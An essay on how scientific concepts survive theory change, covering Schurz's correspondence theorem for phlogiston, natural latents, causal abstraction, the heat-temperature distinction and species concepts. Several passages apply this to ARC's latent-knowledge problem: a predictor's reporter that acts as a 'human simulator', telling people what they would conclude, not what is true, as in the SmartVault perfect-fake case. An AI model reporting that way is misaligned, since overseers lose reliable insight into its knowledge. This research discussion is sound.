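A chemist can test a metal by heating it in air or by putting it in hydrochloric acid. Schurz points out in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* that nobody can predict the result of the second test from the first alone. To predict it, a chemist needs a theory in which a hidden property of the metal is responsible for both results. Schurz's theorem applies to hidden properties that connect the results of different tests in this way.

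Call the old theory *T* and the new one *T*∗. The arrow → means "if … then", and ↔ means "if and only if". The conditions are:

1. **Shared vocabulary.** Both theories can describe the tests and their results in words that belong to neither theory, such as "acid" and "powder". The tests divide the domain of success, *A*, into at least two separate parts, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, with typical results *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on.
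2. **A measurable old term.** *T* contains an expression *φ* that every test can detect: *A*ᵢ → (*φ* ↔ *R*ᵢ). In words, a thing in test *i* gives the result *R*ᵢ if and only if *φ* is true of it. It follows that whatever gives *R*₁ in the first test will give *R*₂ in the second, and that whatever fails one will fail the other.
3. **Recovery through the new theory.** *T*∗ yields the same predictions, and gets from one result to the other through a description in its own theoretical terms. Modern chemistry, for instance, goes from the metal's behaviour in air to a fact about its atoms, and from there to its behaviour in acid.
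4. **Causal normality.** In both theories, a description of a thing's hidden nature implies nothing about which tests it will undergo. The structure of zinc does not determine whether anyone drops it in acid.

If all four hold, *T*∗ contains an expression *φ*∗ such that

*A* → (*φ* ↔ *φ*∗).

Within the domain where the old theory succeeds, the old expression is true of a thing exactly when the new one is. Schurz's proof covers any number of tests, but the idea is easier to see with two.

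1. By condition 3, *T*∗ gets from a positive first result to a positive second result through some description *m*. Whatever gives *R*₁ in the first test satisfies *m*, and whatever satisfies *m* will give *R*₂ in the second.
2. *T*∗ gets from a negative first result to a negative second result through some other description, *n*.
3. According to *T*∗, nothing can satisfy both *m* and *n*. Such a thing would have to react and not react in the second test, so *T*∗ would imply that nobody ever carries out that test on it. Causal normality rules this out.
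4. So in the first test, *m* is true exactly when *R*₁ occurs. A positive result implies *m*, while a negative result implies *n*, which excludes *m*.
5. Starting from the second test instead gives a description *m*′ that is true there exactly when *R*₂ occurs, and that guarantees a positive result in the first test. Let *φ*∗ be "*m* or *m*′". In either test, *φ*∗ is true exactly when the result is positive.
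6. By condition 2, so is *φ*. The two expressions therefore agree throughout *A*.

The proof takes only the measurement statements in condition 2 from the old theory, and Schurz shows that these are consistent with the new one. This consistency matters because the two theories usually contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Schurz also shows that *φ*∗ is unique within *A*, meaning that any two counterparts are true of the same things there.

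### What matches "phlogiston"

According to Schurz, phlogiston theory successfully connected four kinds of reaction: the burning of organic material, the calcination of metals, the dissolving of metals in acids to form salts, and the reversal of the last two. It connected them using the expressions "rich in phlogiston" and "dephlogistication" (the release of phlogiston). The counterparts of these expressions come from a generalised version of Lavoisier's theory, in which other substances can take the place of oxygen.

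| Phlogiston theory | Counterpart in modern chemistry |
|---|---|
| The substance is rich in phlogiston. | The substance is electropositive, meaning that its atoms readily give up electrons. |
| The substance releases its phlogiston. | Its atoms give electrons to the atoms they bond with. |
| The substance takes phlogiston up again. | Its atoms regain electrons. |
| Phlogiston | None |

"Gaining oxygen" is not an adequate counterpart of "dephlogistication", because phlogiston chemists also applied that term to zinc dissolving in hydrochloric acid, where the zinc does not combine with oxygen. In this respect, they had found a broader pattern than the one Lavoisier explained.

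The match is rougher than the yes-or-no form of the theorem suggests. As the theorem requires, zinc crumbles to calx when heated and dissolves in hydrochloric acid, while gold does neither. But copper forms a calx in hot air and hardly dissolves in the acid. In modern chemistry, passing one test does not imply passing the other, so condition 3 fails unless the domain leaves out metals like copper. Schurz also allows *φ* to be a quantity, which would suit electropositivity better because electropositivity comes in degrees.

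The word "phlogiston" has no counterpart because the theory's successes did not depend on any test for it. Chemists could tell that a metal had undergone dephlogistication from what became of the metal, but this did not establish that a substance had left it. Schurz calls the causal relations between dephlogistication and what chemists observed its *outer structure*, and the supposed departure of a special substance its *inner structure*. The theorem preserves only the outer structure, which is the claim that there is some process that has these effects. It does not preserve the stronger claim that there is some substance whose release has these effects. Outer structure can also include relations between theoretical terms, if both have counterparts. For example, releasing phlogiston and taking it up were opposite reactions, as are their counterparts, losing and regaining electrons.

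This explains why the theorem doesn't support the comparison between phlogiston and electrons, and why the comparison is still tempting. Electrons do leave the metal's atoms, but the match between the two processes doesn't depend on anything leaving. Schurz finds the same pattern in the ether theory, where the speed at which ether molecules oscillate corresponds to the strength of the oscillation in an electromagnetic field. The later theory drops the ether molecules, just as phlogiston was dropped. He thinks current physics is in a similar position, because physicists can measure protons in a great many ways but can't isolate the quarks that supposedly make them up.

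Schurz treats the correspondence between "dephlogistication" and giving up electrons as a discovery about the world, not as a claim about what the word always meant. The correspondence holds only where phlogiston theory worked. Within that domain, a translator can reassign the old expression to the new process without making any of the old measurement statements false. This is a restricted translation, but it meets the strict standard that a statement and its translation be true in the same circumstances. Schurz first presented the idea in *Theoretical commensurability by correspondence relations* as a response to Kuhn's claim that no logical or conceptual translation connects the terms of rival theories. Kuhn could reply that the translation still loses what chemists expected of phlogiston as a substance, and Schurz would agree.

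The theorem is less vulnerable than Psillos's theory of reference to Stanford's charge of hindsight. A chemist in 1780 who knew nothing about electrons could have asked which expressions several independent tests could detect, and found that "dephlogistication" qualified and "phlogiston" did not. This criterion doesn't depend on distances or energies, so it also covers the chemical case that Rivat's rule handled awkwardly. But the chemist would still have had to guess which of phlogiston theory's predictions a successor would keep.

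### Terms with no counterpart, or with two

Condition 2 requires at least two tests because a hidden cause with only one effect explains too little. Schurz's extreme example is explaining an event by saying that some power wanted it to happen. Anyone can invent such a power for any event, but it predicts nothing else, so a later theory can account for the event without containing anything that matches the power. Aristotle's physics has a milder form of this fault because it gives each kind of motion its own cause, so a physicist who observes one kind learns nothing about another. Schurz concludes that no correspondence can be established between Aristotle's causes of motion and Newton's physics.

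A term can also have two counterparts that agree throughout *A* but differ outside it. Newton's "mass", for example, has rest mass and relativistic mass as counterparts, and these differ at high speed. Schurz (2009), in *Structural Correspondence, Indirect Reference, and Partial Truth*, analyzes this case and that of phlogiston. Formally, the translator can always use "rest mass or relativistic mass" as the single counterpart, but Schurz admits that this is a trick that does not settle which one the old word stood for.

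For ARC's problem, this limit matters more than the guarantee. "Diamond" easily meets condition 2, since people can recognise a diamond by its hardness as well as its sparkle. A predictor that predicts both correctly, and infers one from the other, should contain a counterpart of "diamond". But if the predictor also represents what people would conclude from the evidence, then "a person would conclude that there is a diamond" is a second counterpart. The two differ only outside the domain, in cases like the perfect fake, and those are the cases people need to ask about.

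The counterpart may also be hard to find. Schurz uses his theorem to argue that parts of our own theories are true. He assumes that some ideal theory could describe reality approximately, in a language within reach of human logic and mathematics. Our well-tested terms would then have counterparts in that theory. He adds that the theory might be too complex for any human brain to understand, even with the help of supercomputers. In that case, nobody could use the counterparts to answer a question, even though they would exist.

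### Why some words stay put

Whether a term's counterparts divide outside the old domain depends partly on what else the word could refer to. Norton describes the possible referents of a word as a space, which can be sparse or dense. Suppose that coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams. The bag must hold 10 coins, because it can't hold 10.2. A weight of 49 or 52 grams would also mean 10 coins, and 11 would become plausible only at around 55. In a sparse space like this one, a description can be somewhat wrong and still pick out the right thing. Fractions form a dense space, where every error changes what the description picks out. For example, 22/7 and 355/113 are both close to π, but they are different numbers, and any change to a fraction's value gives yet another.

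Kuhn wrote that for those who called Copernicus mad, a fixed position was part of what "earth" meant. Norton replies that "earth" had no similar object to refer to instead of the thing under our feet, so both sides were talking about the same planet and at least one was wrong. This explanation does not depend on a particular theory of reference. If possible referents are sparse, a description can keep its referent even when it contains mistakes. If they are dense, even pointing at a sample may not be enough, because someone still has to say which of the sample's many properties the word refers to.

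Norton offers no general way to tell whether a word's space is sparse or dense. He thinks realists will usually find it sparse, because they think the world supplies the referents, while people who think theories construct their own objects will find it dense. The distinction therefore helps explain their disagreement more than it helps settle it. It does not settle the case of "mass" either. How close rest mass and relativistic mass are depends on whether we compare their values at low speed or their dependence on the observer, and Norton gives no measure of distance.

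The distinction between dense and sparse spaces of variables is still useful for thinking about a trained network. The network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can define a new variable by combining them in slightly different proportions. The space of possible variables is therefore dense if we consider only the network. It can become sparse only if few of those variables track anything in the world.

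### Natural latents

A more recent theorem concerns what would single out those few. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latents. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers.

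They assume that each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects the two observations. Once an agent knows the latent, learning *X*₁ gives no further help in predicting *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

They call this *mediation*. A latent satisfies *redundancy* if either observation is enough to determine it, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A latent with both properties is *natural*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural over two well-separated regions of the gas. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting the motion in the other.

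Alice can guarantee the translation, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The argument runs in both directions:

- Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Given Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But they are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent already fixes the value of Alice's.
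- Suppose instead that Alice has the guarantee. Bob could have used *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for its own connection with *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. He could equally have used *X*₂, so hers must be a function of that as well, which is redundancy.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always agree. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first batch's majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

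This is close to Schurz's theorem in form. His separate tests correspond to the two observations, his measurement statements resemble redundancy, and his third condition resembles mediation. Wentworth and Lorell add tolerance for error and a proof that, given their assumptions, no condition weaker than naturalness would be enough. They suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether a concept is likely to survive into future theories.

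The limits are similar too. Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. The agents have to agree about the two observations, though they may disagree about other things, and a superhuman predictor would be useful largely because its predictions differ from ours. Redundancy is also hard to satisfy in the SmartVault. If a perfect fake looks like the real diamond on both cameras, neither picture determines whether the diamond is real, so that fact is not a natural latent over the two pictures, though it might be one over a jeweller's tests. Even where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

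### Interpretations are cheap

That remaining task is hard because researchers can nearly always find an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes all their trusted answers about the vault true. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work around 1930 that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true on some interpretation. If the predictor's state has enough distinct parts, someone can assign the word "diamond" to whichever parts make the trusted answers true, even if those parts represent eggs.

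A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen by accident. A network with 1,000 internal variables has about 166 million different sets of three. Suppose each set yields one yes-or-no signal, and the signals are as random as coin tosses. The chance that a given signal matches all 20 trusted answers is about one in a million, so around 160 signals would match. More answers would eliminate most of these accidental matches, but not an interpretation built on purpose by working out what a person would say and then choosing a reading of the network that makes it true. A reporter that did this would in a sense be translating, but it would be no more informative than a human simulator.

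Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace the part of its state that the map assigns to a variable with the same part from another run, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if that variable were changed in the same way. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for it, even though the test interferes with the computation and so ought to be more demanding than matching answers.

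Their experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Models with random weights could not do this, yet with a sufficiently flexible map they matched a proposed algorithm on 100% of the tests. The map had evidently supplied the structure the researchers were looking for.

Simpler maps were more informative. For a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the network's internal space, came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. That is a good reason to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives another reason, that later parts of a system can easily read information stored in a linear form. But it also cites small networks trained to repeat sequences, which store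 them in a plainly non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A strict limit may exclude the correct translation, as ARC feared a complexity penalty would, while a loose one admits translations that the researchers have in effect invented.

The difficulty remains despite Schurz's uniqueness result, which covers only the old domain and assumes that people can already interpret the new theory's language. Chemists who match dephlogistication with the loss of electrons know what an electron is. They can measure electrons in experiments that phlogiston chemists never performed, and use the results to choose between candidate counterparts that the old reactions cannot distinguish. Researchers who have only a network and a list of trusted answers cannot make that check until they have an independent way to tell what the network's variables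 represent.

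## How heat and temperature became two concepts

The difference between heat and temperature can be observed in a kitchen, whereas the two quantities that Newton's "mass" covered differ noticeably only at speeds he could not have studied. A thermometer in a well-stirred pan of slush on a hot stove stays at 0 °C until the last of the ice has melted, even though the stove keeps adding heat. Yet for about a century, people who owned good thermometers seem to have worked with one concept where physicists now have two. Replacing one concept with two that its users had not told apart is called *differentiation*. Heat and temperature are the best-studied case because psychologists have looked for the same change in children and students as well as in old books.

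### One degree of heat

The Accademia del Cimento, or "academy of experiment", began meeting in Florence in 1657 under the patronage of Prince Leopold of Tuscany. It published its results in *Essays of Natural Experiments*, which opens with instructions for making a thermometer. A glass-blower joins a hollow ball to a narrow tube, fills the ball with spirit of wine, and marks degrees along the tube. The glass-blower must size the ball and tube so that snow never brings the liquid below 20 degrees and the midsummer sun never drives it above 80.

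*An Experiment Concerning the Progress of Artificial Conglaciation*, available to English readers from 1670, describes how the members filled a crystal globe with water, stood it in ice and salt, and watched the level in its long graduated neck. The level rose a little, sank as the water cooled, paused, rose slowly again, and then shot up too fast for the eye to follow. In later trials they lifted the globe out just before the jump and saw the clear water freeze instantly. They recorded the level at every stage, but not how much heat the water had to lose to freeze.

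Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey analysed the academy's work on heat in a 1983 chapter, "When Heat and Temperature Were One". According to Carey's summary in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), the academy's members, who called themselves the Experimenters, thought in terms of sources that act on recipients. They related a single variable, "degree of heat", to mechanical effects. The phrase sometimes meant what is now called temperature and sometimes an amount of heat. Their heat had both a causal strength, like an amount, and an intensity that a person could feel. They never measured these two aspects separately or looked for a law connecting them.

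Having only one term does not prove that the Experimenters had only one concept. They might have lacked one of the modern concepts altogether. Or they might have had both but wrongly believed that the two always rise and fall together, and so let one stand in for the other. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, describe what a real lack of differentiation should look like:

- People never apply the two components separately and systematically.
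- In some contexts they apply both to the same phenomenon, in ways that later look confused.
- They never relate one component without the other to a third concept, and hold no beliefs about how the two are related.

On Wiser and Carey's reading, the Florentines did not lack the concept of heat or of temperature, since they showed traces of both. Nor did they believe that heat and temperature were perfectly correlated, since they had no belief about how the two were related. Kuhn had argued that an undifferentiated concept works as well in its own theory as any other concept does. He denied that it is vague or muddled in itself, and held that it leads to confusion only when people apply it to certain parts of the world.

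John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, found this hard to believe. In a letter to Carey, McCarthy (1983) wrote that anyone who mixes different quantities of hot and cold water needs both an amount and an intensity to make sense of the results. Common experience shows that a little cold water hardly changes the temperature of a lot of hot water. "How then did they manage to remain confused?" he asked. Part of the answer may be that the academy did not study mixing much. None of the headings in the *Essays* mentions it. A person can also expect more cold water to have more effect without thinking of "more" as a second quantity of heat. These points do not fully answer McCarthy's question.

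His own interest was in programming. He thought that all concepts outside mathematics are somewhat confused, so an intelligent program must be able to use a confused concept and amend it when it discovers the confusion. He wanted to express in logic the state of mind of people who had not yet noticed an ambiguity. A modern translator of the Florentines faces a similar problem, because writing "heat or temperature" wherever they wrote "heat" implies that they knew there were two concepts.

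### Why neither modern word fits

If you pour a cup of water at 80 °F into a cup at 100 °F, you get two cups at 90 °F. The heat in the cups adds up, while the temperatures average. (Physicists now prefer to say that the cups contain energy, and to use "heat" only for energy moving from one body to another, but the contrast is the same.) A quantity that adds up is *extensive*, and one that does not is *intensive*.

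Carey contrasts the undivided concept of heat and temperature with the concept held by a two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles. The child's concept could simply be "dog", which adults still use, so it is easy to translate. But no general concept covers heat and temperature as "dog" covers the breeds, and nothing in physics after Joseph Black behaves partly like an amount and partly like an intensity. As with "phlogiston", a translator has to write "temperature" in one sentence and "amount of heat" in the next, and the reader loses track of why the original author connected them.

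Unlike phlogiston chemistry, the Florentine theory contains no unfamiliar words. Carey finds that every term in it has a modern descendant, but still considers it incommensurable with the caloric theory that followed, because its core concepts were related to one another differently. A reader could recognise every word in the *Essays* without suspecting a conceptual mismatch.

### How Black separated them

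The Dutch professor Herman Boerhaave, who died in 1738, taught that bodies left together in a room end up with equal heat in every equal volume, whether they are gold, air or feathers. Pieter van Musschenbroek followed him. Their evidence was that a thermometer gives the same reading on all of them. Black, a Scottish chemist who began lecturing at the University of Glasgow in 1757, replied that they had confused the quantity of heat with its intensity.

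Simple mixtures show the difference. Each one below combines a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram of something cooler.

| Added to the hot water | Halfway temperature | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Water at 20 °C | 50 °C | 50 °C |
| Mercury at 20 °C | 50 °C | About 78 °C |
| Water at 0 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C |
| Ice at 0 °C | 40 °C | About 0 °C |

While the experimenter uses only water, and equal amounts of it, a single "degree of heat" that the two bodies share gives the right answer. With mercury it does not. The water cools by about 2 degrees and the mercury warms by about 58. If the mercury has gained exactly the heat that the water lost, then the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury about 30 times as much. In modern notation,

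*Q* = *mc*Δ*T*,

where *Q* is the heat gained or lost, *m* the mass, Δ*T* the change in temperature, and *c* the specific heat, which differs from one substance to another. It is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree for water and 0.14 for mercury, so about 8 kilojoules changed hands.

Black got the idea from an experiment that Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit had done at Boerhaave's request, using equal volumes instead of equal masses. In Black's worked example, water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 settle at 120, not at the midpoint of 125. (The modern figure would be nearer 116.) Boerhaave knew Fahrenheit's results but still concluded that heat spreads equally by volume, which they contradict. Black found this very surprising, but it is less so if Boerhaave had only one concept for heat and temperature, since equal thermometer readings would then mean equal heat.

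The mixture with ice separates the two concepts completely. The hot water gives up about 335 kilojoules, and the ice absorbs all of it as it melts, without getting any warmer. Black mixed ice with an equal quantity of water at 176 °F (80 °C) and got a liquid no hotter than water about to freeze. He called the absorbed heat latent. Black rejected other natural philosophers' assumption that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to become water. If that were true, he pointed out, a winter's snow would melt within minutes of the thaw and sweep everything away, and nobody could keep ice through the summer in an ice-house.

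He also explained something like the Florentines' sudden freezing. Still water can cool several degrees below its freezing point and remain liquid. When someone shakes it, part of it freezes at once, and a thermometer in it rises to the freezing point because freezing releases heat.

Black explained some facts by heat and others by temperature, and had laws connecting the two. Smith and colleagues say this is why he is credited with the distinction. He spoke of heat as a kind of matter, later called caloric, but the distinction remained after that idea was abandoned. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that his work also changed what a thermometer could show. Earlier instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. The Florentines could read off 20, 40 and 60 degrees, but had no established sense in which the difference between 20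 and 40 equalled the difference between 40 and 60.

If a member of the Florentine academy asked today whether ice gains heat as it melts, both "yes" and "no" would mislead him, because his concept of heat also covered temperature. But a reporter could tell him that his thermometer will stay still in the melting ice while an equal weight of hot water beside it loses most of its heat to the ice, and he could check this in an afternoon. A Newtonian told about protons in a collider could not run a comparable check. The Florentines seem to have needed a new question more than a new instrument, which suggests that some of our own concepts may also cover two things that we could already tell apart.

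### Weight and density in children

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder thought that young children start with one vague concept of quantity, which later separates into size and weight. Some children told them that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. Smith and colleagues tested this idea on 78 children aged 3 to 9 in Massachusetts. The children predicted which of eight cubes would fit into a box and which would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. Four of the cubes were either small and heavy, such as a steel one, or large and light, such as a Styrofoam one. A child with a single concept of size and weight should do worse on these than on the other four.

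The children gave only 11 wrong answers out of 624 about the box. They found the bridge harder, but they were wrong less often about the conflicting cubes (10% of predictions) than about the others (14%). Most of their mistakes were about two cubes whose weights were near the borderline, and adults hesitated over the same two. So children who misjudge popcorn probably have both concepts but also falsely believe that bigger things weigh more.

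Weight and density gave a different result. The youngest children understood weight as how heavy a thing feels and had no concept of density. Children of about 5 to 7 had one concept that combined "heavy" with "heavy for its size", and by 8 or 9 they had two separate concepts. The combined concept is understandable because calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A suitcase can be heavy for a child, or a telephone heavy for a telephone, and "heavy for its size" can seem like another such comparison.

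Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, calls this concept "degree of heaviness", after the Florentines' degree of heat. Children who have it are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Many secondary school students never replace it, even though science lessons aim to help them do so.

Others doubt that experiments can reveal a child's concept so directly. Kloos (2010) argues that each answer depends jointly on what the child knows and what the task demands, so nobody can isolate "a competence that is yet blind to differences between density and heaviness". Kloos and Somerville (2001) cite a 1993 experiment by Kohn in which preschool children understood the link between an object's density and whether it floats. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that children lack a concept of density at 3 or 4, unless they can respond to density when judging whether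 objects float without having a concept they can use elsewhere. The best defence is agreement among many tasks. Carey reports that the same child tends to answer consistently when sorting, ordering and measuring things, which unrelated slips would not explain.

### Learning a word before its meaning

Teachers can tell a child that density is weight divided by volume, but the child understands "weight" as degree of heaviness, so the definition uses a concept the child does not yet have. Carey borrows an image from Quine to explain how people acquire such a concept, and she calls the process Quinian bootstrapping.

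1. The learner memorises new words together with the relations between them. These words are *placeholders*. At first "density equals weight divided by volume" means little more than "something equals something else divided by something".
2. The learner describes the facts to be explained in the old concepts, for instance that two blocks of the same size can differ in heaviness.
3. The learner uses the new symbols to model those facts, with the help of analogies, thought experiments and extreme cases, and keeps adjusting the two to fit each other.
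4. In the process the words acquire their new meanings, usually several of them at once.

Smith later designed a school curriculum that works this way. Teachers ask pupils who say that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams how 50 grains can weigh something, and have them weigh a fingerprint on a very sensitive balance. Pupils then work with pictures of boxes that contain evenly spread dots. Twelve dots in four boxes make three dots per box, and twelve dots in six boxes make two. Once pupils are used to the pictures, the boxes stand for volume, the dots for weight, and the dots per box for density. The pictures show how two objects can have the same weight but different densities, and pupils can use them to work out a rule for what floats, which they could not state before. Pupils' progress depends on arithmetic. According to Carey, children who think that whole numbers are the only numbers do not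 yet see matter as continuous or weight as something that adds up, while those who understand that numbers can be divided without end see both.

Wiser (2012) draws on the history of science in the same way to design computer models for teaching heat and temperature. Wiser and Amin (2001), in *is heat hot?*, had success with lessons that integrated the physicist's view of heat with the everyday one. They relate this success to the trouble young adolescents have when a teacher presents the two views as equally valid alternatives. In another project, successive groups of 100 to 200 eighth graders took versions of a 13-week course with the same basic experiments. Understanding at the end was two to four times higher when students had to predict each result and explain their mistakes, and when they thought of heat as something that flows. Believers in caloric thought of heat in a similar way,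 so a picture that physicists have abandoned can still help people learn the difference between heat and temperature.

Scientists use placeholders too. Johannes Kepler coined *vis motrix* for whatever comes from the sun and moves the planets, and inferred many of its properties from analogies with light and magnetism. The concept was a precursor of Newton's gravity. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" in a similar way. In a passage quoted in University of Warwick teaching notes, Carey writes that they learn the relations among the terms "without being able to define" them using concepts they already have, much as Kuhn described.

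### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a really new concept. His argument can be put in three steps:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and then test it.
2. A person can form a hypothesis only from concepts that he or she already has.
3. So a learner who arrives at the right hypothesis already had the concept, and has learned only a word for it.

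Definitions can build complex concepts out of simpler ones, but very few words have definitions that work. Fodor concluded, at least at one time, that the concepts behind nearly all single words are innate. Few people can believe that the concept of an electron is innate, but explaining where the argument goes wrong takes some care.

Carey argues that learners don't need to be able to state the hypothesis at the start. They can begin with a placeholder, a symbol they can store, repeat and calculate with before it has its eventual meaning. Her clearest example is counting. American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but take another year and a half or two to learn that counting shows how many things there are. They learn what "one" means first, "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". Then they notice that each step along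 the memorised list goes with one more thing in the set, and extend this to the rest of the list. None of their earlier capacities could represent exactly seven. One keeps track of up to three or four individual objects, and another gives only approximate amounts.

Critics reply that the last step is circular, since a child who sees that every number word stands for one more than the word before seems to have the concept of a number already. Carey's defenders answer that a learner can use analogy to match one structure to another before understanding the second. For example, someone who compares an atom to the solar system carries over the idea that small things circle a larger one and drops the idea that the centre is hot. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) defends bootstrapping against another critic, Georges Rey, but treats it as one mechanism among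 others.

Her reply seems enough to defeat the strong conclusion, because it shows how a learner can acquire a concept in stages, which Fodor's argument does not allow for. It explains less well why the child extends the pattern correctly, when four examples fit any number of other rules. Perhaps people are born disposed to do so. But a disposition to acquire a concept under the right conditions is much less than having it. The Florentines were presumably born with the same dispositions as Black, yet they did not have the concept of temperature.

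Kepler had to invent his placeholders without knowing whether they would lead to usable concepts, while a child gets them from adults who already have the concepts. This difference is encouraging for people trying to learn from a better-informed AI system, because they would be closer to the child's position if they could get the system to supply suitable words and pictures.

### Old intuitions in trained adults

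Learning the new concepts does not seem to remove the old ones. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked what happens to people's naive theories after they learn scientific ones. In the version they published the following year, as Scientific American describes it, 150 college students judged 200 statements, some of which went against untrained intuition. "The moon revolves around the Earth" fits both intuition and science. "The Earth revolves around the sun" describes the same relation and is also true, but it goes against how things look. Students were slower and less accurate on the statements that went against intuition. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give another pair, "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight". The second conflicts with the same intuition that leads a child to think Styrofoam weighs nothing.

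Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington repeated the test with 104 younger adults (average age about 20) and 48 older ones (average age 65). The test covered ten subjects, including thermodynamics. The conflict was still there more than four decades after people had learned the science. Shtulman, quoted in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*, says that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace" what people first believed.

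The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for its cause. People hear about the weight of bricks far more often than the weight of bubbles, and unfamiliarity alone could slow them down. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the delay on questions about the earth and the sun, but quick wrong answers there might still come from how the sky looks rather than from a whole earlier theory that people still hold. The results fit Kuhn's picture of bilinguals who have to remember which language they are speaking, and they suggest that even well-trained people sometimes forget this under time pressure.

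### Whether children resemble past scientists

Carey and Spelke have proposed the developing child as a case study in how theories change. The comparison has limits, several of which Carey accepts. Unlike scientists, children do not propose theories deliberately or know that they are testing them. Some researchers doubt that children have theories at all, and think that everyday physics consists of many separate pieces of knowledge that people apply one at a time. The resemblance is also partly a product of the method, since Smith and colleagues took their model of differentiation from the history of science and used it to decide what to look for. Their negative result on size and weight eases this concern by showing that the model does not fit everything.

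Children learn their words from adults, so it is hard to see how their language could become incommensurable with ours. Carey admits that she knows of no word that children use and adult language lacks, as modern chemistry lacks "phlogiston". But she argues that children have to attach the words they hear to concepts they already have, so a word can mean something different to a child than to an adult.

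Easy conversation with children doesn't prove that they share our concepts. After Carey said in a talk that preschoolers have a different concept of a baby, a listener, Barbara Dosher, asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they did, and added that dogs have baby dogs, cows have baby cows and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said no, "worms have short worms". He explained that a baby is a small and helpless creature that needs a bigger one to look after it, and a small worm can do everything that a big one can. Carey grants that the story alone could show a different belief instead of a different concept, but all the boy's answers had been correct until his mother asked about worms.

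## How the species concept divided into several

Physicists who separated heat from temperature stopped using the single concept that had covered both. Biologists have also found several concepts behind the word "species", but they still use the word and use the concepts side by side. Carl Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century Swedish naturalist who began modern classification, thought of a species as a form of life that God had created with its own distinctive traits. On that view, every organism belongs to exactly one species, and a naturalist only has to find out which. Charles Darwin gave biologists a reason to doubt this. If a species splits gradually, there may be no exact moment at which it becomes two.

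### Three definitions and two bears

Biologists have since proposed dozens of definitions. Three of the most important are these:

- Under the *biological species concept*, which the ornithologist Ernst Mayr proposed in the 1940s, a species is a group of populations that interbreed, or could, but do not interbreed with other such groups.
- Under the *phylogenetic species concept*, a species is the smallest branch of the tree of life that biologists can tell apart from the rest. One version requires its members to share an inherited trait, or combination of traits, that no other organisms have. Another requires the branch to include all the descendants of a common ancestor.
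- Under the *ecological species concept*, a species is a lineage, meaning a line of populations descending from one another, that has its own way of life. Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1976 with oaks in mind, because different kinds of oak often exchange genes and yet remain distinct.

Polar bears and brown bears show how the definitions can lead to different classifications of the same animals. According to The New York Times (2024), the two lineages split about half a million years ago but have interbred several times since, and about 10% of the DNA in brown bears today comes from polar bears. So their hybrids must have been fertile. But polar bears hunt seals on the Arctic ice and brown bears live on land further south, and traits that help one can be a disadvantage to the other.

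| Concept | What a biologist would check | Number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, read strictly | Whether the bears can interbreed | One |
| Ecological | Whether they live in different ways | Two |
| Phylogenetic, first version | Whether a population has an inherited trait that the others lack | Two, or more if some isolated brown bears have a trait of their own |

In practice, most biologists who use Mayr's concept still count two species when there is some interbreeding. That makes the first row match the second, but they must then decide how much interbreeding is too much, and the definition gives no figure.

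### How much the counts differ

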